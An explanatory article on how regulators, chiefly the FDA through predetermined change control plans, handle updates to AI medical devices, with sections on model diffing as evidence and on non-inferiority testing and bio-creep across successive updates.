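# Regulating AI model updates: medical device change control and the use of internal model comparisons as evidence

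## Why is it hard to regulate an AI system that keeps changing?

An AI model learns its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, and its developer can change that behaviour at any time by training it further. This is awkward for regulators, who usually examine a product once and then authorise what they examined. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold there, has worked on this problem since at least 2019. It now lets manufacturers agree some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists the planned changes and how the manufacturer will make, test and release each one.

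Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also change their models after release. *Diff Mining* (2026) points out that updated versions of state-of-the-art models are now commonplace, and many of them refine an earlier release. Some researchers have started to compare what these versions compute internally as well as what they output. Device regulation is existing law and practice, but the use of internal comparisons by regulators is still mostly an idea.

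### The update problem

*Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) named this difficulty the "update problem". Once a regulator has found a medical AI system safe and effective, it must choose whether to authorise only the version it evaluated or a system that keeps learning from new data. This choice rarely arises with drugs and ordinary devices, since a pill, for example, does not change after approval.

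The FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, uses the usual terms for the two options, "locked" and "adaptive". A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input every time and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process with two stages. It first learns, for example from new cases in its training data, and an update then puts the new version into service. Anyone who wants to check the new version before it is used on patients has to do so between those stages.

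These are two ends of a spectrum. A manufacturer that retrains a locked algorithm once a year and ships the result falls somewhere in the middle, and for a long time manufacturers went little further than that. As late as 2023, *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) reported that regulators had approved only locked systems.

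*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes how medical images change over the years as hospitals buy new scanners, patient populations shift and diseases present differently. Radiologists adjust to these changes, but a locked model does not, so its performance on new images declines until someone retrains it.

Letting the system learn also carries risks, and these are less predictable. Hatherley and Sparrow discuss catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learning from new data overwrites what it had learned earlier and suddenly gets worse. A model may also learn something false, as when a well-known system for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated asthmatic patients as low risk because of a real but misleading correlation in its training data. An adaptive system could acquire a similar error after approval,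 when no one is checking for it. And if each hospital's copy learns from its own patients, the copies diverge, and a regulator who approved one product becomes responsible for many.

Babic and colleagues thought the choice between locked and adaptive algorithms does not address the central risks, which they traced to concept drift (the relation between the inputs and the right answer changes), covariate shift (the mix of patients changes) and instability (similar patients get different outputs). A locked algorithm is exposed to all three. They therefore wanted regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans written in advance for future changes. The FDA went on to build its policy around such plans, so the disagreement remains.

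### When a changed device needs a new review

In the United States, a device's route to market depends on its risk. A device of low to moderate risk usually goes through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If no predicate exists, the manufacturer can ask for a De Novo classification, and later devices may then use the new one as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on comparison to another device, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations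 up to June 2026, of which 1,553 were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were PMAs.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterward. When a device changes, the manufacturer has generally had to submit a new 510(k) or, for a PMA device, a supplement to the approval.

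Not every change counts. Under the regulation, a manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it makes a major change to the intended use, the purpose for which the FDA authorised the device. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this to software. A patch that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the device to its specification, usually goes into the manufacturer's own files. Several of the other principles bear hard on machine learning:

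- An improvement counts as much as a deterioration. A manufacturer that retrains a model in order to improve clinical outcomes significantly will probably need a new 510(k) for that reason alone.
- Good test results do not remove the obligation. If the risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer must submit, even when every test comes out as expected.
- The manufacturer compares the changed device with the one the FDA last cleared, not with last month's version, so a long run of small changes can add up to a submission.
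- A complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even with the same performance claims and the same risks, because it may affect performance indirectly.

The 2019 discussion paper accordingly expected that many AI modifications, including retraining on new data and changes of architecture, would need review before release.

Long reviews give manufacturers a reason to hold back updates. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports median review times for AI devices of 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for a De Novo request and 349 for a PMA. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) identifies another reason, which is that proposing an update signals a deficiency in the product already on sale, and the FDA might then refuse or delay the fix. González and colleagues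 cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices reported an update with new data. I would not blame the rules entirely, since many of the products were only a few years old and their performance had not yet declined badly, but 2% is strikingly low for a technology promoted for its ability to learn.

### Why a change in weights is hard to read

A simple model for a bedside alarm illustrates what is inside a trained model. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1: H, for how far a patient's heart rate is above normal, and O, for how far their blood oxygen is below normal. It computes two intermediate numbers, a = H + O and b = H − O, and then a score, 2a − b. The alarm sounds when the score is above 1.3. For a patient with H = 0.5 and O = 0.3, a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and the score is 1.4, so the alarm sounds.

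The multipliers in those formulas (1 and 1, 1 and −1, 2 and −1) are the model's weights. In a real model, training sets them. The values 0.8 and 0.2 are activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes one input. The two activations represent oxygen together. Whenever O rises by 0.1, a rises by 0.1 and b falls by 0.1, whatever the heart rate. That direction of movement is a feature, meaning a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Heart rate has its own direction, in which a and b rise together.

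Large models have many layers, nonlinear steps between them and far more activations, and researchers don't start with a list of the directions. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a working assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) also describes a complication called superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

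Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, from its current weights, on new data. Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes the alarm on records from another hospital and two weights move, so that a = 0.9H + O and b = 1.2H − O. Comparing the old and new files shows that one weight fell by 0.1 and another rose by 0.2, and both changes look small. But multiplying out the weights shows that the score has changed from H + 3O to 0.6H + 3O. The alarm now gives heart rate 40% less weight and treats oxygen as before, so the patient above scores 1.2 and sets off no alarm.

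A large change in weights can also leave behaviour unchanged. If someone swaps the positions of a and b in the original file, along with their multipliers, four of the six weights change but every patient still gets the same score. The size of a change in weights is therefore a poor guide to the size of a change in behaviour.

Changes to ordinary code are easier to assess than changes to a trained network. In one example from the FDA's 2017 guidance, laboratory software cut off a specimen's barcode at an invalid character, reading "12345%678" as "12345". An engineer can find the faulty lines, read the correction and say which function it affects. Code changes can still have unintended effects, and the guidance warns that these are more likely where software lacks clear boundaries between its modules. A trained network is close to the extreme case of this. Its weights have no comments explaining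 them, many of them contribute to any one output, and with billions of them nobody can work through the calculation by hand. The root of the difficulty, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

The kind of update also matters. A retrained model keeps its architecture, the layout of its layers and connections, but gets new weights, either by fine-tuning or by a fresh training run on more data. A new model may have a different architecture, in which case its weights cannot be compared directly with the old model's. The FDA's discussion paper classes both as changes to performance, so long as the inputs and intended use stay the same, but examining the model's internals is a very different task in each case. Frontier developers make both kinds of update. *Diff Mining* stresses releases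 that refine an earlier model, while Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that new language models often have novel architectures.

### Three kinds of evidence about an update

A regulator could ask how the developer made the update, how the new version behaves, or what changed inside it.

Evidence about process covers the training data, the training procedure and the people who approved the release. Device law already relies heavily on this kind of evidence. Manufacturers must document and approve design changes whether or not the FDA reviews them, and they must validate any process whose results later inspection and testing cannot fully verify. Training a neural network arguably fits that description well. The weakness of process evidence, which Barez and colleagues identify, is that even a perfect record of training does not show what the model learned.

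Tests measure behaviour directly and are the evidence that matters for most purposes, but they have gaps. If the manufacturer of the toy alarm tested it only on patients with normal heart rates, the old and new versions would score every patient identically. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) makes the general point that evaluations can detect only what their designers built them to measure, so they miss unexpected shifts between versions. Even a thorough test of the algorithm may not settle whether patients are better off. Gerke and colleagues discuss an FDA example of a retrained alarm that warns of a patient's collapse 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms. Staff may learn to discount the earlier alarm if they see no sign of trouble when it goes off.

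An internal comparison, which researchers call model diffing, examines how the two versions' representations differ. Its main attraction is that it can show testers where to look. For the toy alarm, it would show that the heart-rate direction had moved and the oxygen direction had not, so a tester would know to try patients with fast heart rates. Jiralerspong and Bricken liken it to version control, where programmers review what changed instead of rereading the whole program, and they hope it will reveal "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing test covers. They suggest that such a comparison could have flagged the excessive flattery in an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its public release, though they offer this as a hypothetical.

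There are good reasons to doubt the value of internal model comparisons as evidence. *Simple LLM Baselines* found that an improved method that uses a language model to describe the differences did about as well as one built on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features. If simpler methods find the same things, a regulator has little reason to require the harder ones. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, think it is unclear whether current techniques are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. A comparison that finds no change is also ambiguous, because the method may have missed one.

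It is unclear whether internal comparison can give regulators evidence they could rely on beyond what process records and tests already provide. Supporting a decision to release or block an update takes much stronger evidence than giving a tester a useful hint. It requires knowing how often the method misses real changes and how often it reports changes that make no difference.

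## How does a predetermined change control plan work?

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA decide on changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA reviews the planned changes and tests along with the device. If a later update matches the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking again or waiting for the FDA to review the test results.

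### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper proposed that manufacturers submit two documents. The "pre-specifications" would describe what the manufacturer expected to change as the algorithm learned. The "algorithm change protocol" would describe how it would make those changes and control their risks, under four headings: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The later guidance keeps all four. The 2019 paper was more permissive than that guidance in letting the pre-specifications include some changes to the device's intended use.

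The FDA accepted such plans for some time before any statute mentioned them, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section (U.S. Code, *§ 360e–4*), a manufacturer doesn't need a PMA supplement or a new 510(k) for a change consistent with an authorised plan.

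The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot bring an unsafe or ineffective device to market by promising to fix it through retraining. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Under the statute, the FDA can choose whether to require that the plan include performance requirements for the changes, labelling updated to reflect them, and notification if the device does not function as intended.

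Section 515C also requires a company that wants to use an updated device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA originally authorised. Otherwise a new product could qualify by resembling an update that no FDA reviewer had examined. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after going through a later 510(k), according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

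The statute covers all devices, but the FDA wrote guidance for AI first, publishing a draft in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found the two versions much alike and thought the most notable difference was a broader title that covers all AI, not only machine learning. The trade publication Healthcare Dive also highlighted a new section on version control. The FDA published a draft for other devices in August 2024 and listed finishing it as a priority in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* (CDRH is the FDA's device centre).

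The FDA reissued the AI guidance on 18 August 2025, apparently with small changes. The FDA's *FY 2025 Real Time Report* classes the reissue as Level 2, the category for guidance that sets out existing practice or makes minor changes of interpretation. The agency can publish Level 2 guidance without inviting comments first. The FDA's summary of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) has the same three parts and routes to authorisation as the December text. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, which that text also had.

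The Level 2 label is weak evidence that the changes were minor, though. In January 2026 the FDA used it for substantial changes to two other guidance documents, according to Eurofins' *Regulatory must reads*. Parts of the December 2024 text may therefore no longer stand.

The 2024 text relies throughout on the FDA's quality system rules, which govern how manufacturers document and approve design changes. Those references are now out of date. AABB's *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that new rules built on the international standard ISO 13485 took effect in February 2026. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar when taken as a whole, so the change probably affects the paperwork more than the way a plan works.

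### Which changes qualify

A plan opens with the description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, the reason for each, and the performance it expects afterward. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each precise enough for the manufacturer to verify (show that the software meets its specification) and validate (show that it does its job for the people who use it).

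Only changes that would otherwise need a new submission belong in the plan. The FDA names these as changes that may be suitable:

- better measured performance, after retraining on new data of the same type from the same intended population
- new inputs or new compatible equipment, such as images from another make of scanner or the patient's age as an extra input
- limited changes in use, for example support for a subgroup of the existing patient population once the manufacturer has enough data on it

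A hypothetical example in the FDA guidance shows which changes a plan allows. A manufacturer of software that analyses skin lesions plans to support more smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. Under this plan, it can add two phones that meet the specification and perform as well as the original camera. It cannot add a heat-sensing camera, because that technology was not in the plan, and it cannot turn a tool for doctors into an app that advises patients.

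In another example, a manufacturer has software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and retrains the model on the same images to find collapsed lungs as well. The manufacturer still needs a new submission, even though the new function is exactly as accurate as the old one.

Good test results can't justify a change to a device's intended use, partly because a 510(k) device must stay substantially equivalent to its predicate, which requires the same intended use. The intended use also determines which patients belong in the test, which errors matter and how much harm each error does, so tests that the FDA accepted for one use may provide very little evidence about another.

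The agency is nearly as strict about changes to the indications for use, the more detailed statement of which conditions and patients a device is for. It thinks most such changes would be hard to assess in advance, but it may allow some, such as naming an additional device that works with the product. It also judges each plan by the risks of the specific device, so a change that is suitable for one product may not be for another.

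Manufacturers can in principle use automatic updates. The FDA guidance covers "continuous learning", in which software installs changes to the model without a person deciding on each one, but the FDA has committed only to "consider" such plans. It regards them as more complex, suggests that manufacturers limit how far an automatic update may go, and asks them to discuss their plans with the agency before submitting anything.

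The manufacturer must also state whether every device will get the same update or whether copies will adapt to particular hospitals or patients. If copies will adapt, it must describe which local conditions justify a change. This makes the manufacturer consider how copies might diverge before it ships them, but each copy still needs its own evidence.

### How the manufacturer makes and tests a change

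The modification protocol is, or should be, the longest part of most plans. It describes how the manufacturer will make each change, in enough detail for the FDA to judge the method without seeing the result.

*Data management.* The manufacturer uses training data to build the model, tuning data to choose between candidate versions, and test data to measure the chosen version's performance. The FDA wants the manufacturer to keep the test data away from the developers and generally to draw it from hospitals that did not supply the training data. It also asks how the manufacturer will make the data representative of the intended patients, including by age, sex and ethnicity, and when the manufacturer will stop using old data.

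It also includes a question about repeated use of the same test set, which is a hazard for products that are updated often. If developers test ten retrained models on the same cases and keep the best, its score may be partly due to luck. After a few rounds, the team has also learned a good deal about cases it was never meant to see.

The protocol must also describe the reference standard, which is the best available account of each patient's true condition. If clinicians provide that account, the FDA wants to know how many there were, what information they had and how they resolved disagreements.

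The manufacturer specifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a drift in the incoming data or a set date. The plan may also cover changes to the model's architecture, such as the number of layers in a neural network, if the manufacturer justifies each one.

*Performance evaluation.* Here the manufacturer sets the study design, performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria (the results an update must reach before release). The FDA recommends comparing the new version with both the original device and the most recent one. The comparison with the original catches small losses that add up. Suppose an update may lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity, and each update loses one. If each version is compared only with its predecessor, every version passes, and after five updates the device has lost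 five points. The third update would fail a comparison with the original, because the total loss would by then be three points.

The protocol should also commit the manufacturer to recording any failure and withholding the update. The exception is that the manufacturer may test again if it investigates a failed test and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when, for example, a file was corrupt. But the manufacturer itself decides whether there was such a cause, and it has an interest in finding one.

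The update procedures cover how the manufacturer will deliver the new version, what it will tell users and how it will watch for problems afterward. The FDA asks whether users can decline an update, whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version, and whether it will rerun old patient data if the new model might give a meaningfully different answer. The labelling should describe only the version in use, because users who read about a planned improvement may rely on it before the device has it.

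The protocol has to connect each planned change to its own methods, and the FDA suggests a traceability table for the purpose. Its sample has this pattern:

| Planned change | Data management | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification 1 | Method A | Method D | Method G | Method J |
| Modification 2 | Method A | Method E | Method H | Method J |
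| Modification 3 | Method B | Method F | Method I | Method J |

All three changes share one release procedure, and two share a way of handling data, but each has its own retraining method and test. In a real plan, every cell would also give the page number where the method is described. The table makes it easy to spot a planned change that no test in the protocol addresses, which is a common weakness.

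### Weighing the changes together

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer describes the plan's benefits and risks. For each change, it compares the modified device with the unmodified one and explains how the tests in the protocol address the risks. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The FDA asks the manufacturer to cover effects on the rest of the product too, such as hardware that the software controls.

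Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Imagine that the maker of a bedside monitor plans both to retrain its model to raise fewer false alarms and to support a new finger sensor. The retrained model might raise fewer false alarms by ignoring very brief drops in blood oxygen. The new sensor might smooth its signal, so that a serious drop looks brief. Each change could pass its own test while the combination fails to detect patients in danger.

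A thorough impact assessment would identify this interaction and add a test of the two changes together. But someone has to think of the interaction in advance, which is hard to guarantee with a trained model. The FDA's advice to keep the list of changes short helps, because three changes can form four combinations of two or more, while ten can form more than a thousand.

### From a finished update to its release

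The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device submission and cites it by title and version number in the authorisation letter. If the agency and the manufacturer can't agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device. The public documents should summarise the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements without disclosing trade secrets.

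When an update is ready, the manufacturer works through the following steps, which the FDA sets out in a flowchart:

1. It checks whether the change is in the description of modifications. If not, the ordinary rules for changed devices apply, and the manufacturer decides under those whether it needs a new submission.
2. If the change is in the plan, it checks whether it made and tested the change as the modification protocol requires. If not, it will probably need a new submission, because a PCCP contains only changes that would have needed one anyway.
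3. If the update satisfies both conditions, the manufacturer records its analysis, updates the labelling and releases the new version.

The manufacturer does all of this itself. It must generate the same evidence it would have sent to the FDA, but keeps it on file instead. If it later submits the device again for another reason, it summarises the updates it has made, and the FDA does not intend to reconsider whether they were adequate. The FDA reviews the initial submission more closely in exchange for not reviewing these updates, and relies on the manufacturer's quality system to control them.

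The FDA can therefore reject a plan because the manufacturer's quality system is poor. It must refuse a plan in a PMA application if the manufacturing methods or facilities do not meet the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it can withhold clearance only if the failure to meet those rules is likely to create a serious risk to health.

A manufacturer that does not or cannot follow its plan has deviated from it. One FDA example concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains the model for a patient group named in the plan, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The change needs a new submission, even though the plan lists it and the new model may be excellent, because the FDA agreed to a particular way of measuring success and the manufacturer used another.

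The FDA says that deviating from the plan by releasing such an update would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded". These are legal terms, and a device can be adulterated without any physical defect. Selling an adulterated or misbranded device across state lines is a prohibited act, and the FDA can respond by seizing products or seeking an injunction. The guidance consists of recommendations, but a manufacturer must follow a plan once it has obtained one.

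A manufacturer does not deviate from its plan by skipping a planned change, sending the FDA a new submission instead of using the plan, or making a small change that never needed a submission. Altering the plan usually requires the FDA's authorisation, because a new acceptance criterion or test could affect safety as much as a new model. For a 510(k) device, the manufacturer may be able to use a quicker "special" 510(k) if well-established methods exist for evaluating the revision.

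### The patient monitor

In one of the FDA's examples, intensive care monitoring software reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a model detects patterns that appear as a patient starts to become unstable. Staff stop responding to alarms when too many are false, so the manufacturer obtains a PCCP that lets it retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

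The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to make a device less sensitive, but it would then miss real emergencies. The plan therefore requires false alarms to fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device, which is the largest loss of performance allowed. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but if the original monitor detected 90% of episodes and the margin were two percentage points, the test would have to show, with allowance for chance, that the new version detects at least 88%.

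In the first scenario, the manufacturer retrains and tests the model as the protocol requires. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users about the change, documents it and releases the new version without a submission.

The FDA describes the aim as maintaining or increasing sensitivity, but the acceptance criterion allows a small loss. With the numbers above, and a very large trial to remove most of the uncertainty, a version that detected 89% of episodes could pass. In 1,000 emergencies, it would miss ten more than the original did. That trade-off may be worthwhile if staff respond faster to the remaining alarms. The FDA accepts it when it authorises the plan, not when the update appears.

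In the second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model to improve sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms stay the same, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, while the old version could only detect it at the onset. To advertise this, the manufacturer needs a new submission, because the plan did not include prediction or a method for testing it. The protocol might compare each alarm with the patient's condition at that moment, whereas a test of prediction needs rules for how early a warning must come and how to count a warning when the patient recovers without help.

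The example does not address what happens if the retrained model reduces false alarms as planned and also acquires the new ability, but the manufacturer makes no claim about that ability. The update would meet every criterion, yet the alarm may now sound at a different time and nurses may respond to it differently, as Gerke and colleagues warned about a similar alarm. The manufacturer might report the new behaviour or might never find it. In the FDA's scenario somebody happened to notice the new ability, but the agreed tests would not have ensured that anyone did.

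### The international principles of 2026

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators that tries to align their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90) on 6 August 2026. It had consulted on a draft the year before, as Al-Faruque reports. N90 gives five principles: a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, transparent, and designed for the whole life of the product. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published the same principles for machine learning devices in 2023.

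The IMDRF's N90 covers all medical device software, with or without AI. Its three elements closely match the FDA's, although it calls the modification protocol a "change plan" and has no separate heading for retraining. Like the FDA's guidance, it requires changes to stay within the original intended use. N90 is more demanding than the FDA's guidance on acceptance criteria, at least in its wording. The criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful, so a statistically significant result on a measure that makes no difference to patients would not be enough.

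N90 also calls for continued monitoring of the cumulative changes and confirmation that the growing body of evidence still supports the intended use. It includes a description of the changes' cumulative impact only "where possible", while the FDA asks for one without that qualification.

IMDRF acknowledges that preparing and reviewing a plan takes extra time and could delay a product's launch. It suggests that a manufacturer worried about this can leave the plan out of its first application and include it when it first submits a change. That also seems sensible because a company with a year of experience on the market will have a better idea of what needs changing.

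N90 imposes no requirements and does not list acceptable types of change. Regulators differ over which changes need a submission, and therefore over what a plan can usefully contain. Some may not allow a device to adapt to one hospital or one patient, and some do not accept plans at all. So a manufacturer cannot write one plan and expect to use it everywhere, even though Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) refers to "burgeoning global adoption".

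### The EU, the UK, Canada and Japan

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies certify most devices above the lowest risk class. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer needs its notified body's approval for changes to a certified design that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The regulation as adopted had no equivalent of section 515C. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would let manufacturers and notified bodies agree on predetermined change control plans.

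The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own rule for changes to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and also AI for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. The provider must put such a system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act explicitly excludes changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation.

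This is essentially the same idea as a PCCP, but with fewer safeguards. The provider must describe the planned changes in detail and explain how it will keep the system compliant. The Act does not require a separate protocol like the American one, with retraining methods and release criteria for each change. For many high-risk systems outside medicine, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so the same company may write the plan, approve it and decide whether an update falls within it.

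A notified body normally checks the documents for medical devices, but it is uncertain how far the AI Act will govern these devices. Its high-risk rules were originally due to apply to them from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year, and in December it proposed that the rules should largely not apply to devices directly.

The UK has supported PCCPs for several years. In 2022, the MHRA made adaptive AI part of its reform programme for medical software, under the name Project Ship of Theseus. British device law still rests on regulations from 2002, which predate PCCPs.

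Canada's system is closer to the American one. Health Canada's guidance on machine learning devices, which became final in February 2025, allows a manufacturer to include a PCCP in its licence application. The plan has the same three parts, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying to amend its licence each time.

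Japan had a statutory scheme before the United States did. Since September 2020, an amendment to its device law has let manufacturers get a plan of changes confirmed in advance, under a system called IDATEN. The manufacturer then notifies the authorities of each planned change instead of applying for a new approval. An American manufacturer generally just records the update in its own files, so the Japanese authorities have more complete information about which versions are in use.

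## How do regulators test whether an updated algorithm is still good enough?

When a manufacturer updates a device under an authorised plan, the FDA does not see the test results before release, so the acceptance criterion has to separate good updates from bad ones without a reviewer's help. For most diagnostic software, the criterion concerns sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. If a program flags 90 of 100 patients who have a brain bleed and 20 of 100 who don't, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%.

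A manufacturer can usually raise sensitivity at the expense of specificity, or the reverse, by moving the software's threshold for raising a flag, so a criterion for only one of them is easy to satisfy. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) therefore defines an acceptable update as one that is better on at least one measure and not meaningfully worse on any other. The FDA's patient monitor example likewise requires false alarms to fall while sensitivity stays within a margin.

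### Proving that an update is not much worse

No trial can prove that two versions are exactly equal, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. A non-inferiority test asks instead whether any loss is smaller than the agreed margin. The manufacturer measures the difference between the new version and the reference version, then calculates a lower confidence bound, which is a cautious estimate of that difference. In a one-sided 5% test, the bound lies above the true difference in only about 5% of trials. The manufacturer may release the update only if the bound is above minus the margin:

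(new − reference) − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

Suppose the original device has a sensitivity of 90%, the margin is three percentage points, and the new version scores 88% in the trial. The observed loss of two points leaves one point of the margin for uncertainty, so 1.645 standard errors must be less than 0.01. If the manufacturer tests each version on a separate group of n patients with the condition, the squared standard error is (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / n, or 0.1956 / n. The update therefore passes only if n is at least 5,293. If both versions had scored 90%, about 540 patients per version would have been enough.

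Only patients with the condition count toward these numbers. If one person in 20 has it, finding 5,300 cases means examining about 106,000 people, unless the manufacturer recruits patients who are likely to have it. Even with 5,300 cases, a version that is truly two points worse would pass only about half the time, because its observed loss would often exceed two points. For an 80% chance of passing, the manufacturer would need about 12,100 cases per version.

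Running both versions on the same patients requires far fewer patients. Most cases are easy or hard for both versions, and only the cases on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose the old version alone detects 3% of cases and the new version alone detects 1%. The observed loss is again two points, but testing both versions now takes only about 1,100 patients in total. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, recommend this paired design for AI updates in general.

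They also warn against a similar-sounding rule that lets manufacturers release an update unless the trial finds a statistically significant loss. In a trial with 200 patients per version, the old version might detect 180 and the new one 170. That five-point loss isn't significant at the 5% level, so the update would pass. The smaller the trial, the easier it is to pass under this rule. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and a small trial usually fails it.

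Zhang and colleagues simulated an update tested on 32 patient groups or other subsets, with 512 cases in each. In one subset, performance fell by 2.2 points, when the limit was 2. The update passed the "no significant harm" rule in 99.7% of trials, but passed a non-inferiority test in only 2.6%. Because the drop was only just over the limit, the 99.7% doesn't show how often the rule would miss more serious failures. Still, the rule gave almost no protection against a drop that the limit was meant to prevent.

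### How small losses add up

Small losses can add up when a manufacturer compares each update only with its predecessor. If a device starts with 90% sensitivity and the margin is three points, five updates that are each truly two points worse than the one before can all pass, leaving sensitivity at 80%. Larger trials make this worse because they make it easier to prove that a two-point loss is smaller than three points.

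Statisticians call this bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where each new drug may only need to be non-inferior to the last. Feng and colleagues argued that the risk is greater for software, because a manufacturer can change it quickly and cheaply, and can look at earlier results before proposing the next version.

They simulated several approval policies for software that sorts patients into two groups, with a margin of five points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first scenario, the proposed versions gradually declined. Each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one version to the next. In the second, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. In the third, the developer kept proposing large improvements. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version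 in the first two scenarios and the average sensitivity over time in the third.

| Approval policy | Gradual decline (final) | Improvement, then ups and downs (final) | Large improvements (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | uninformative | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
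| Compare with every approved version, fixed error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Compare with every approved version, budget that grows with proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

When successive versions gradually got worse, comparing each one only with the last led to bio-creep, the accumulation of small losses across updates. Sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven points. Comparing only with the original prevented this but did badly once the software had improved, because a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still beat the original, so patients lost the earlier gains.

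This is a good argument for the FDA's request that manufacturers compare each update with both the original and the previous version. Comparing it with the original would stop the five-update decline at the second update, and comparing it with the previous version prevents a sudden drop after earlier updates have improved performance.

The two comparisons together still allow a slow decline from a peak. Suppose the first update raises sensitivity from 90% to 96%, and the next four each lose two points. Each of those four is within three points of its predecessor, and the last, at 88%, is within three points of the original, so all of them can pass even though the device is now eight points worse than at its best. The policies in the last two rows of the table prevent this by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. A manufacturer could include this comparison in its plan,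 but the FDA doesn't ask for it in its guidance.

### The price of controlling errors

Every test can also give the wrong result by chance. An update exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test. If a manufacturer tests ten such updates on separate data, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

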